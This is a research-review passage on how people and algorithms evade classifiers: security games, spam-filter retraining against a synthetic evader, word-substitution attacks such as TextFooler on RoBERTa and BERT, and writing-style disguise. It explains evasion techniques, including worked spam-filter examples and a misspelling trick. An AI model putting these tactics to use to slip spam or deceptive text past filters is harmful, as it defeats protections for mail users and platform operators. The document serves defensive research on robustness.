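The best evidence for these models comes from security games, in which people can see all the options and their values. A defender has too few guards to cover every place, so she posts them at random according to fixed probabilities. The attacker learns the probabilities and picks a place to attack. The usual experiment has three guards and eight doors, modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Each door has its own reward for the attacker if it is unguarded and its own penalty if it is guarded.

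In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) tested people against a program that was then in use at the airport and assumed perfectly rational attackers. The 218 participants played 2,960 games in total. In one set of rewards, when people saw the exact probabilities, only 12.5 per cent chose the door that the program expected, the same share as if they had picked one of the eight doors at random.

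This doesn't mean that people chose at random. When several doors are equally good for the attacker, the program assumes that he will pick the one that suits the defender best, but a perfectly rational attacker has no reason to do that. Pita and colleagues also chose rewards that made small departures from the program's prediction very harmful to the defender.

Because of the wrong prediction, the defender lost an average of 2.19 points per game with the perfect-rationality program in this set of rewards, but only 0.33 with a strategy that allowed for two human tendencies. That strategy guarded against any choice within 2.5 points of the attacker's best, and assumed that people lean towards believing that guards are spread evenly. In another set of rewards, however, the perfect-rationality program did significantly better than every alternative when people knew the probabilities. Pita and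 colleagues later beat it by 0.15 points on those rewards with a different setting of their own strategy.

Yang and colleagues tested quantal response, which Pita and colleagues had not, in 70 games that each had at least 80 players. Defences based on it did significantly better than those from the perfect-rationality program in six of seven sets of rewards. The model predicted individual choices poorly, since 67 per cent of people chose a door other than the one it rated most likely. It was better at predicting how a group's choices would be spread over the eight doors. The distance between the predicted and actual shares, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.22 or 0.23 for quantal response, depending on λ, and 0.76 for perfect rationality.

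The perfect-rationality model does badly on this measure partly because it puts all its probability on one door. A fairer comparison is with a guess that gives each door the same chance. Yang and colleagues don't report that figure, but it can be estimated from the ones they do. If a share s of people choose the door that a model is certain about, and the model's distance is d, then the distance for the even guess is

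√(d² + 2s − 9/8)

With d = 0.76 and s = 0.33, this is about 0.34. Quantal response still predicts better than the even guess, but most of its advantage over perfect rationality comes simply from spreading probability across the options.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, report that defences based on quantal response had lost to a method with no model of human behaviour. That method simply limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker makes a mistake. They suspected that the weak point was the assumption that people work out expected values, so they replaced the value of each door with a weighted sum:

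−9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty)

The penalty is a negative number. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people's choices in 10 games. According to these weights, raising the chance of a guard by 10 percentage points deters people as much as 2.7 extra points of reward attract them, and a point of penalty affects their choices less than half as much as a point of reward.

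They then tested both versions on 100 other sets of rewards, counting a prediction as correct if a statistical test found no significant difference from what people chose. The weighted sum was correct in 51 per cent of cases and ordinary quantal response in 8 per cent. Defences based on the weighted sum also beat the method without a behavioural model, with 13 significant wins and 1 loss in 22 sets of rewards. When Nguyen and colleagues improved that method, partly by giving it the same weighted sum, their lead narrowed to 5 wins and 3 losses.

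Unlike the work on the synthetic evader, these experiments tested transfer to new people. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit as stand-ins for real attackers. Although the defence used weights from Mechanical Turk workers, it did better than the perfect-rationality program in all 22 sets of rewards, significantly in 19. Its lead over the method without a behavioural model was smaller, with 6 significant wins and 3 losses.

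The experts were more rational than the workers, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. If two doors differed in value by 2 points, the experts would choose the better one 86 per cent of the time and the workers 82 per cent. The gap is small, and λ seems to depend on the game as well as on the people. Yang and colleagues had estimated 0.55 for Mechanical Turk workers in other games, so the two groups of workers differed more than the workers and the experts did. λ also depends on the units, because doubling all the rewards and penalties would halve it if people's choices stayed the same. *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (2018) describes how to estimate a separate λ for each player, which would show how much individuals vary.

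The weights transferred less well to a larger game with 24 doors and nine guards. The defence based on them did better on average than the method without a behavioural model in 14 of 22 sets of rewards. After Nguyen and colleagues estimated new weights from 388 choices in the larger game, it did better in 18. A model with three weights needs little data to adapt, whereas a synthetic evader would need many new submissions for hundreds of classifiers.

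Attackers in these games have a much easier task than someone facing a spam filter, because they choose once from a short list and can see all the numbers. The results show that simple models of human error can improve a defence, but not that these models would predict how people rewrite an email.

### Misjudging a known scoring rule

Another way to model mistakes is to assume that people optimise correctly but for the wrong classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose participants divided 10 hours between the parts of a college application, suggest that people see the weights of a scoring rule but misjudge their importance. They describe the distortion with a function from research on how people perceive probabilities:

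p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ)

At γ = 1, people see the weights correctly, and lower values mean more distortion. Suppose a classifier gives the interview a weight of 0.8 and the cover letter 0.2. At γ = 0.6, a person perceives the interview's weight as 0.67 and the cover letter's as 0.33, and so would spend too little time on the interview. For more than two parts, the function applies to the running total of the weights, so, oddly, their order matters. Listing the cover letter first would give perceived weights of 0.74 for the interview and 0.26 for the cover letter.

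Most participants who faced unequal weights made the mistake that this model predicts. With two parts, they gave the more important one 2.13 hours too few on average. Ebrahimi and colleagues calculate how strong the distortion would have to be to explain the choices: γ would have to be at most 0.64 with two parts and at most 0.55 with four. This calculation doesn't test whether the distortion is the cause, and they didn't use the model to predict the choices of new people.

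Some of the choices point to other causes, so a model with one kind of bias would not account for them. Of the 48 people who faced unequal weights, four put all their hours into the most important part, which is the opposite mistake. When the weights were similar, everyone who went wrong spent too long on the résumé, which had started with a lower score than the cover letter. People may also have spent time on the least important part because they disliked leaving anything untouched.

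Biased people are worse at gaming a classifier, but their mistakes don't always help the firm that runs it. In simulations by Ebrahimi and colleagues, some qualified applicants misjudged the classifier's weights and fell just short of the threshold, while some unqualified applicants still passed. The firm could then do worse than it would have with perfectly rational applicants, in one case even though it knew about the bias and had adjusted its classifier.

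## A spam filter retrained against simulated people

Ke and colleagues built their synthetic evader partly so that others could use it to train better filters. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen did this in 2016 with a method they call RAD, for "retraining with adversarial examples". They first retrained classifiers against optimisation-based attacks, then retrained a spam filter against the synthetic evader and tested it on emails written by people. These emails did much less damage than the algorithms' attacks, so Li and colleagues concluded that automated attacks probably overestimate the risk of evasion in many settings.

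### The retraining loop

Owners of spam filters already retrain them on messages that got through. In an example from Li's slides, an email with the words "cheap" and "mortgage" scores 2.5, above the filter's threshold of 1. The spammer adds "Joy" and "Oregon", lowering the score to 0.5. Retraining raises the weights of the two spam words and makes the added words lower the score by less, so the altered email scores 2.5 and the spammer looks for another change.

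Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, a later journal article on the same method, call this a weak solution. Spammers adapt quickly, and each round of retraining needs people to label many new messages. RAD instead simulates the contest before the filter goes into use:

1. Train the classifier on the available data.
2. For each spam message in the original data, ask the evasion oracle what the attacker would send instead.
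3. Label these attacks as spam and add any that aren't already in the data.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the oracle produces nothing new.

RAD changes only the data, so it works with any learning algorithm and, in principle, any oracle. In Li and Vorobeychik's experiments, the loop usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

The aim is to reduce what Li and colleagues call adversarial risk. Uesato and colleagues use the same term for the loss from the most damaging permitted change. Here it means the loss from whatever the oracle would send:

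adversarial risk = Σ loss(f(x), legitimate) + Σ loss(f(O(f, x)), spam) + penalty

The first sum covers the legitimate messages in the training data and the second covers the spam. O(f, x) is the message an attacker sends against filter f when the message they would ideally send is x. The loss is large when the score is far on the wrong side of the threshold, and the penalty discourages large weights. Ordinary training minimises the same formula with x in place of O(f, x).

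Minimising this risk directly is hard because any change to the filter also changes the attacks. Li and Vorobeychik had an exact method for linear filters, but it could handle only 15 to 30 features. On emails with 30 features, RAD did nearly as well and was much faster.

### The modelled attacker

In most of the experiments, the oracle was an algorithm that weighs evasion against cost. In the original version of the problem, the attacker minimises

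min{0, f(x′)} + c(x′, x)

A blocked message brings no benefit, however close it is to the threshold. A delivered one brings a benefit equal to its distance below the threshold. This is awkward to minimise, so Li and colleagues have the attacker minimise a simpler quantity:

Q(x′) = f(x′) + c(x′, x)

They do this with the greedy search described earlier, which they call coordinate greedy.

The simpler formula makes the attacker more aggressive. Li and colleagues prove that whenever the original attacker would find evasion worthwhile, minimising Q gives an equally good attack. But Q also rewards lowering the score while it is still above the threshold, so an attacker who minimises Q may carry out an evasion that the original attacker would not consider worthwhile.

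### Two rounds on the four-word filter

The four-word filter from earlier was

score = −1 + 2(free) + 1.5(winner) − 1(meeting) − 0.5(regards)

and the spammer's message, with "free" and "winner", scored 2.5. Suppose that removing "free" again costs 3 and that every other edit costs 0.1. The search removes "winner" and adds "meeting" and "regards". It keeps "free", since removing it would lower the score by only 2. The altered message scores −0.5 and gets through.

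The defender labels this message as spam and retrains. A crude learning rule would be to raise the weight of every word in the missed message by 0.5, which gives

score = −1 + 2.5(free) + 1.5(winner) − 0.5(meeting) + 0(regards)

The attack now scores 1.0, so the filter blocks it. In the second round, the search removes "winner" and adds "meeting", but this message also scores 1.0. Removing "free" would lower the score by 2.5, which still doesn't justify the penalty of 3. The oracle therefore returns the original message and the loop stops. A legitimate email with "meeting" and "regards" scores −1.5 and still gets through.

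The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. If removing "free" cost 2.2, the first round would be the same, but in the second round the search would remove "free" as well. The only filter word left would be "meeting", and the message would score −1.5. The attack would cost the spammer 2.4 and bring a benefit of 1.5, so it wouldn't be worthwhile under the original formula. RAD would still add the message to the data as spam, although the filter can't distinguish it from a real email about a meeting.

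### What the final training loss guarantees

When the loop stops, the training data already contain every message that the oracle would send against the final filter. The training loss therefore includes the loss on all of these attacks, plus the loss on the original spam and on attacks from earlier rounds. Because the added losses cannot be negative, the final training loss is at least as large as the filter's adversarial risk, which is at least as large as the lowest adversarial risk that any filter of the same kind could achieve.

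This gives the defender an easily computed upper bound. If the training loss is low, the oracle's attacks on the training spam must mostly fail. The bound doesn't directly cover new spam, and it holds only for attackers who do what the oracle predicts.

The retrained four-word filter shows how the bound can fail. It correctly classifies the legitimate email, the original spam and the attack from the first round, each by a margin of at least 1, so a common measure of loss would be zero. But a spammer can write "fr3e w1nner", which contains none of the four filter words, so it scores −1 and gets through. The oracle's penalty for removing "free" from the feature vector was 3, but the misspelling takes the spammer almost no effort, so the real attacker has found a better attack than the oracle produced.

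Li and Vorobeychik also point out that greedy search can miss the best attack even when the costs are right, and that the proof assumes the oracle has only one possible answer. In the earlier example where every edit cost 1, four messages got past the four-word filter at the minimum cost of 2. Training on one of them wouldn't necessarily block the other three.

They partly fix the first problem by using random restarts and adding an allowance for missed attacks to the bound. With 100 spam messages and a 1 per cent chance of missing the best attack on each, their formula gives an allowance of about 5.4 mistakes at 95 per cent confidence. The allowance covers attacks that the search misses, but not misspellings that the cost function treats as deletions.

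### Tests against optimisation-based attacks

Li and colleagues tested RAD on two standard datasets. One was a large collection of emails from employees of the energy company Enron, with the relative frequencies of 2,000 words as features. The other was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network as classifiers. They also varied the size of the attacker's penalty for changing an input.

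When the attacker cared little about cost, the ordinary classifiers did badly, especially on email. The retrained ones kept high accuracy, precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter catches) almost regardless of the attacker's cost. On unattacked inputs, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones.

These results show that RAD works well against the kind of attack it trains on. Li and colleagues also tried attackers whose cost function differed from the one the defender had assumed, and the retrained filters still did well. This is useful because a defender will never know the cost function exactly. But these attackers still optimised over the same features, so the tests provide little evidence of how RAD would handle people who misspell words or stop trying.

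Some of the successful attacks may not have been valid. In one digit experiment, the attacker had to make a 1 pass as a 2 or a 7. Li and colleagues observe that an image had to look nearly like a 2 before the linear SVM misclassified it. If a person would also read it as a 2, the classifier has hardly made a mistake. The email attacks have a similar problem. The search edits a list of word frequencies, and nobody turns the result back into an email, so a successful attack may represent a message that no longer contains a sales pitch.

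### Tests on what people wrote

For the human test, Li and colleagues trained one SVM on the Enron data in the ordinary way and another with RAD, using the synthetic evader as the oracle. The evader generated attacks using up to 10 simulated submissions. They measured both filters' recall on the 10 spam and phishing emails from Ke and colleagues' experiment, including the altered versions that participants had submitted.

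Li and colleagues report that people seemed much less able to evade the ordinary filter than the optimisation-based attacks were. This result is the basis for their claim that automated attacks overestimate risk. They also report that the filter retrained on simulated people caught significantly more of the real submissions than the ordinary one, which they take as a sign that the synthetic evader is a fairly good model of human behaviour.

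The comparison between people and algorithms was far from even:

| | Optimisation-based attacks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Filter they attacked | The filter under test | Apparently a different filter |
| Information | The filter's score for any message | "Blocked" or "delivered", plus a payoff score for delivered messages |
| Number of tries | No fixed limit in the main tests | 20 |
| Cost of edits | Set by the researchers, and sometimes very low | Lower pay for every costly change |
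| Messages | Enron data | 10 spam and phishing emails |
| What counts as an attack | The final result of a search | Apparently every submission |

The first difference may be the most important. The participants' filter was naive Bayes, although Li and colleagues call it an SVM. Ke and colleagues also used training data from a collection called TREC, while Li and colleagues trained their filters on Enron email. The submissions therefore appear to be replayed attacks that people wrote against one classifier and the researchers scored against another.

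An attack can look much weaker when it is replayed against a different filter. For example, the padded messages that got past one of Wittel and Wu's filters all failed against the other. A participant who spent 20 attempts learning which words helped against the naive Bayes filter might have learned little about the SVM, but the algorithms searched for weaknesses in the same filter the researchers then tested.

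The result also depends on how successes are counted. Li and colleagues show recall over the 20 queries, so they seem to have counted each submission separately, including early guesses. But a spammer can test 20 versions and send a million copies of the one that works, so only the best version matters to them. In the original experiment, 23 per cent of submissions got through when there was no noise. If each attempt independently had that chance, 99.5 per cent of people would get at least one message through in 20 tries. Attempts by the same person on the same email aren't independent, so the true share is probably lower, but it could still be far above 23 per cent.

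Some of the submissions came from the noisy tasks, in which people wrote less evasive messages. Li and colleagues don't say whether they excluded these submissions. If they didn't exclude them, part of the weakness they attribute to people came from the noise.

The algorithms also had far more information than the participants. Li and Vorobeychik state that their modelled attackers have white-box access, including to the score function, whereas the participants saw no score for a blocked message. In a supplement, Li and colleagues tested attacks limited to 30 or 40 queries, which is much closer to what the participants had. They don't report running those attacks on the same 10 emails, which would have made a better comparison.

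The algorithms' results also depended on how heavily the researchers penalised changes to the message. An algorithm makes no changes and always fails if the penalty is high enough, and it may delete the whole sales pitch if there is no penalty. People could therefore look stronger or weaker than the algorithm depending on the penalty chosen. A fair comparison would apply the same penalty to both, or at least compare attacks that changed the message by the same amount.

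People may still be much less effective than a white-box attack. The original experiment is better evidence for this than the replayed submissions, because its participants attacked the same filter that scored their submissions. Most of their attempts failed, whereas an attacker who knew the weights would have got through on the first try. A white-box attack would therefore poorly predict how often inexperienced people succeed on a given attempt.

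This test doesn't establish the broader claim that automated attacks overestimate risk in many settings. It gives no evidence about professional spammers, and it doesn't show that the algorithms overstate the worst case. They would overstate it if their altered messages were useless as spam, but the human test didn't measure that.

### How much the simulated people helped

The second finding avoids some of these problems because it compares two filters on the same set of human submissions. If replaying the submissions made them weaker, it probably did so for both filters. The retrained filter caught more, so retraining improved recall on these emails. It is less clear that the improvement came from predicting how people behave.

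Adding almost any extra spam to the training data can make a filter stricter. Suppose the original four-word filter were a naive Bayes classifier whose score is the log odds that a message is spam. Training on two copies of every spam message would double the odds, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to every score. This alone would block three of the four two-edit attacks that got through in the earlier table, because they scored −0.5, 0 and 0. It would also block legitimate emails that had scored just below the threshold, even though the copies contain no new information about attackers.

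Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge that RAD gives malicious messages more weight in training, but say this doesn't seem to do much harm on ordinary data. They note that the bound no longer holds if the defender removes or reweights the added attacks to restore the original balance. All 10 emails in the human test were spam or phishing, so recall on them doesn't measure how many legitimate messages the retrained filter would have blocked.

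A simple control would have been to retrain another filter on the same number of randomly edited spam messages, then adjust the thresholds so that all the filters blocked the same share of legitimate mail. If the filter trained on simulated people still caught more of the human submissions, the improvement could be attributed to the synthetic evader. Li and colleagues don't report a test like this. They also don't report how a filter retrained on greedy attacks did on the human submissions, which a defender would want to know when choosing between the two oracles.

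The retrained filter may also have learned indirectly from its own test data. Li and colleagues emphasise that they used the synthetic evader only in training and real submissions only in testing, but Ke and colleagues had fitted the evader to submissions from the same experiment, based on the same 10 emails. Li and colleagues don't mention setting aside any participants or emails to prevent this overlap. The filter might therefore do worse on an email that the evader had never encountered, or on people with other habits.

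Li and colleagues also don't make clear how they applied the evader to the new filter. The evader's predictions cover only the 500 words that the naive Bayes filter checked. Li and colleagues may have given the SVM the same words, but they don't say so.

Li and colleagues ran a larger test on the Enron data, where the synthetic evader also generated the attacks used for evaluation. Retraining again made the filter much more robust, and its performance hardly depended on how many submissions the evader made. Since the same model generated the training and test attacks, this shows that RAD can defend against its own oracle even when that oracle doesn't optimise anything, but it doesn't show whether the filter would stop real people.

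RAD's bound doesn't answer that question either. Even if the loop runs until the evader produces nothing new, a low training loss applies only to the submissions that the evader predicts. The evader predicts averages better than it predicts the best submissions, so the bound is least likely to hold for the people most likely to get spam through.

Research on other classifiers suggests that the choice of oracle can matter a great deal. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) reports on a neural network that detects Android malware. Against one attack that altered the apps themselves, retraining on that kind of attack raised the network's robustness from 59 to 81 per cent. Retraining on attacks that changed only the feature vector raised it to only about 64 per cent, and in some other tests made the network less robust than it was before retraining. Similarly, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues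 (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, report that training language classifiers on small word substitutions doesn't make them more robust to human adversaries.

These results support training on realistic attacks, but they don't show that this particular synthetic evader is realistic enough. The most direct test would be to let new participants attack the retrained filter and see its responses. A few such attempts would reveal more about it than thousands of messages written to beat the old filter. Li and colleagues only rescored old submissions, whose writers couldn't react when the new filter blocked them. Someone who saw that "free" with "meeting" no longer worked might try "fr3e" next.

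## People and algorithms attacking the same text classifiers

For a fair comparison, people and algorithms need to attack the same classifier with the same inputs. Li and colleagues didn't do this for spam, but *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) did it for film reviews. Participants changed individual words in a review to make a classifier misjudge whether the reviewer liked the film, and four algorithms attacked the same reviews. Other people then read the altered reviews to see whether they still expressed the original opinion. Although nobody profits from fooling a film-review classifier, spammers have a similar problem because they must get past the filter without spoiling the message.

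### Film reviews, one word at a time

The classifier was RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on a large body of text. Mozes and colleagues trained it further on reviews from the film website IMDb, after which it classified 93.8 per cent of test reviews correctly. They gave each of 43 Mechanical Turk workers four reviews and lost two of the 172 results to technical errors.

Participants could replace words but not add or delete any, and were instructed to preserve the meaning and grammar. They had to submit at least 15 versions of each review. After every submission, they saw the classifier's confidence and each word coloured by its influence on the decision. People in the spam experiment got much less feedback. When an attempt failed, they learned only that the filter had blocked it.

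The four algorithms also had only black-box access. TextFooler ranks words by influence and replaces them one at a time with words of similar meaning. Genetic keeps a pool of altered reviews and further changes the most promising ones. BAE removes a word and uses a language model to suggest replacements. SememePSO picks replacements that share basic units of meaning with the original word and searches through combinations of them.

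| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Sentiment survived | Both | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |

The first column of percentages is the share of the 170 reviews on which the attack fooled the classifier. The second is the share of those successful attacks in which readers still saw the original sentiment, based on the average of three or four ratings. Multiplying the two gives roughly the share of reviews on which the attack both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. The query counts cover only attacks that did both.

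People fooled the classifier more often than BAE and Genetic did, but they were the least successful at fooling it while preserving the review's sentiment. On that measure, they trailed BAE and Genetic by only 5 to 7 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 170 reviews and 43 people, but their gap behind TextFooler was far too large to be chance.

The rate of valid success is approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with an exactly neutral average rating, although a review that reads as neutral has arguably lost its sentiment. Counting these texts would lower the rates, probably most for people, because people's edits shifted the ratings furthest. The measure also counts a clumsy review as a full success and does not reflect how many queries the attacker needed.

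### Why people lost the meaning more often

In a practice round without the rule about meaning and grammar, the same people fooled the classifier on 86 per cent of reviews. With the rule, this fell to 49 per cent, and readers found that 42 per cent of those successes had changed the sentiment anyway. Mozes and colleagues also gave the task to researchers who worked with language software. These researchers succeeded even less often than the crowd workers, perhaps because they followed the rule more strictly.

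The quickest way to make a negative review look positive is to put in positive words. People were told to preserve the meaning, but nothing in the interface seems to have stopped them from doing this. The algorithms could choose only from replacements that their software allowed, however loose that limit was, so the experiment compares people and programs working under different constraints.

The scoring may also have put the human participants at a disadvantage. Readers judged the first version that fooled the classifier, even if the participant had submissions left to restore some of the meaning. A real evader would send the best version. Participants also had little reason to persist. Mozes and colleagues report paying a flat $12.40 with no bonus for success, and the four reviews took nearly two hours on average, although the researchers had expected the whole session to take less than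 one.

People averaged 10.9 queries, far fewer than the algorithms, but this count leaves out the queries used to colour the words, as Mozes and colleagues acknowledge. The program measures a word's influence by replacing it with a token the classifier doesn't know and checking how much the confidence changes, which takes 200 queries for a 200-word review. Including these queries would bring the human total to about 211, still below BAE's 293 and TextFooler's 515, but no longer by a factor of 27 or more. If the interface recalculated the colours after every edit, people would have used more queries than TextFooler.

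Mozes and colleagues suggest that future studies limit the algorithms to the same number of submissions as the people. They also suggest letting people rephrase whole passages, because the word-by-word rule prevented participants from using many of the ways people can change a text.

### How much of the meaning survives

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the category that people assign to it. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) reports that people still classified texts altered by Genetic correctly and found them similar to the originals. The film-review experiment largely supports both papers' claims about categories, but other studies dispute their claims about meaning.

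Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed people original and altered texts and asked them to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The TextFooler attack averaged 3.28 and the Genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed as the minimum for a valid attack.

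Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge individual word replacements made by four algorithms attacking BERT, the network on which RoBERTa is based. They took 100 replacements from each algorithm and showed each one to ten people, with the changed word highlighted in a short fragment of text. On average, the judges at least somewhat agreed that the meaning survived in 24 per cent of TextFooler's replacements and 3 per cent of BAE's.

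Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how many successful attacks contain only acceptable replacements. If v is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) × v^i

TextFooler's v is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word has a 24 per cent chance of being valid. The chance drops to 5.8 per cent for two words and 1.4 per cent for three. Across all attack lengths, an estimated 4 per cent or so of TextFooler's attacks are valid, and about 1 per cent of BAE's.

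The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes together. But acceptable replacements may also cluster, since some texts contain many words with close synonyms, which would make the estimates too low. In the extreme case, where the replacements in each text are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, about 24 per cent of TextFooler's attacks would be valid.

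Even 24 per cent is far below the 93 per cent that Mozes and colleagues found, mainly because the two studies measured different things. In one review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which more or less reverses the meaning. Someone judging that word alone would surely reject the substitution. Readers of the full review still gave it the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of the text made the reviewer's opinion clear.

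Shorter texts give readers less context to correct for a bad replacement. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine algorithms on film and business reviews of at most 50 words, with 378 participants. These readers identified the sentiment correctly in 72 per cent of altered texts and 89 per cent of originals. The studies compare as follows:

| Attack | Sentiment survived, full reviews (Mozes and colleagues) | Sentiment read correctly, short texts (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Single replacements that kept the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) |
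|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 93% | 86% | 24% |
| Genetic | 86% | 84% | not tested |
| SememePSO | 82% | 64% | not tested |
| BAE | 82% | 55% | 3% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues count every misread text as an invalid attack, but their readers also got 11 per cent of the originals wrong. Suppose that readers make mistakes at the same rate on altered texts, and that p is the share of attacks that really reversed the sentiment. Then

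0.888(1 − p) + 0.112p = 0.719

and p is 22 per cent, rather than the 28 per cent they report. For TextFooler alone it is about 4 per cent. On sentiment, therefore, the two studies nearly agree about TextFooler, and they differ most on BAE and SememePSO.

### What stricter limits do to the success rate

Morris and colleagues also tested how well TextFooler works when it has to avoid replacements that change a sentence's meaning or make it ungrammatical. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings, and scores each replacement by how closely its list matches the original word's. A perfect match scores 1, and TextFooler normally accepts anything above 0.5. Morris and colleagues raised this minimum to 0.9, set a minimum of 0.98 for the similarity of whole sentences, and added a grammar checker.

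The average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0 to 13.9 per cent on IMDb reviews, and from between 87 and 95 per cent to between 5 and 15 per cent on four other datasets. The limit on single words mattered most. Removing it raised the success rate on IMDb back up to 87.1 per cent, while removing the grammar checker changed the rate by only about one point.

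The 13.9 per cent figure probably underestimates valid attacks. Hauser and colleagues point out that people accepted some replacements that fall well short of these limits, so the stricter program also rejects good edits.

They also found that TextFooler checks each new version of a sentence against the previous one instead of the original, so the text can drift a long way in small steps. When they made it compare with the original, without raising the required similarity, its success rate dropped from 85 to 25 per cent on news articles and from 90 to 49 per cent on business reviews.

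A high success rate may therefore come from loose limits rather than a better search method. When Morris and colleagues gave TextFooler and Genetic the same limits, Genetic succeeded slightly more often (95.0 against 91.1 per cent with loose limits, and 12.0 against 10.6 per cent with strict ones), but it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's large lead over Genetic in the film-review experiment may thus have had little to do with its search method.

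The same doubt applies to TextFooler's lead over people. Under the strict limits, its rate of 13.9 per cent is lower than people's 28 per cent, but people's attempts only had to preserve the sentiment to count. Mozes and colleagues didn't have anyone judge the human replacements individually. If they had, people's rate would almost certainly have fallen too.

### What readers notice

An altered text may look odd even if it keeps its meaning. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected that a computer had altered 60 per cent of the attacked texts, compared with 21 per cent of the originals. Unclear meaning raised suspicion the most. Participants suspected 87 per cent of the attacked texts they rated least clear and 26 per cent of those they rated clearest.

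These figures may overstate how suspicious an ordinary reader would be. The questionnaire told people that some texts were computer-altered. The researchers also deliberately included as many heavily edited texts as lightly edited ones, and people found the heavily edited texts more suspicious. Participants judged about 69 per cent of the texts correctly. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, because half the texts were altered. Readers in the study by Morris and colleagues did equally well on TextFooler's texts, but got only 59 per cent right when the texts were altered under the stricter limits.

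People's edits didn't look clearly more natural than those by algorithms. In the film-review experiment, Mozes and colleagues compared successful attacks that had kept the review's sentiment. On a five-point scale, people's edits lowered the naturalness rating by 0.50 points, compared with 0.67 for TextFooler, 0.20 for BAE and 0.17 for SememePSO. Readers rated Genetic's versions slightly more natural than the originals. None of the differences between people and algorithms was statistically significant, but the comparison included only about 48 human attacks, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

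People did fairly well on grammar. According to a grammar checker, 35 per cent of their versions had more errors than the original, compared with 22 per cent for SememePSO, 37 per cent for Genetic, 57 per cent for TextFooler and 92 per cent for BAE.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A phishing email has to look as though a bank wrote it, so awkward wording could ruin it. Someone who wants cheap pills may not care that the advertisement is full of misspellings. Morris and colleagues give the example of a pirated document, whose readers know someone has altered it and don't mind. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise say that different threats need different tests, and that they don't mean to call the algorithms worse than claimed.

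### Disguising a writing style

People have done better than a machine at hiding who wrote a text. The main experiment is in *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012), and several of the authorship studies mentioned earlier reused its texts. Each of the 45 participants from Mechanical Turk supplied at least 6,500 words of their formal writing, from which classifiers learned their style. The participants then described their neighbourhood in about 500 words while trying to hide their style, and described their day while imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy.

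Brennan and colleagues automated the disguise by translating ordinary passages into German, Japanese or both, and then back into English. They report that translation lowered the classifiers' accuracy only a little and often garbled the meaning, whereas disguise by hand nearly defeated the classifiers.

The people who disguised their writing style had no feedback from a classifier and spent about an hour on the whole task. The film-review participants had constant feedback and did much worse, but they had to work within someone else's text instead of writing their own.

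Round-trip translation is also a weak algorithm to compare people with, because it isn't an optimisation-based attack and changes text without regard to the effect on the classifier. Brennan and colleagues mention earlier work by Kacmarcik and Gamon on the *Federalist Papers*, a set of anonymous 18th-century political essays, in which 14 targeted changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift the apparent author from James Madison to Alexander Hamilton. But, as in the tests of RAD on Enron email, Kacmarcik and Gamon changed only the feature vectors and never turned them back into text.

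Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated the study with new writers, whose texts they had collected in 2019. They added something the original lacked, a control group that wrote about their neighbourhood without trying to hide anything. With ten possible authors, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, the main classifier identified the following shares:

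| Text | Author correctly identified |
|---|---|
| No disguise | 36.6% |
| Writer hid their own style | 14.0% |
| Writer imitated McCarthy | 21.5% |
| Translated through Japanese | 23.6% |
| Translated through German | 26.5% |
| Translated through German and Japanese | 28.9% |

The control group shows that the original study overstated the effect of disguise. Brennan and colleagues took their baseline of over 80 per cent from the participants' existing writing, where the classifier could also use the topic as a clue because people often submit several pieces on the same subject. In the replication, a new topic alone caused the classifier to miss nearly two-thirds of the writers who made no attempt to hide.

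Compared with the control group, hiding one's style by hand reduced the classifier's accuracy above chance by 85 per cent. Imitation reduced it by 57 per cent and translation through Japanese by 49 per cent. Translation worked much better than it had in 2012, when it ran on older statistical software, and Google has since switched to neural networks. The new translations mostly kept the meaning, but misspellings caused errors, such as one writer's "footbal" becoming "foot bales".

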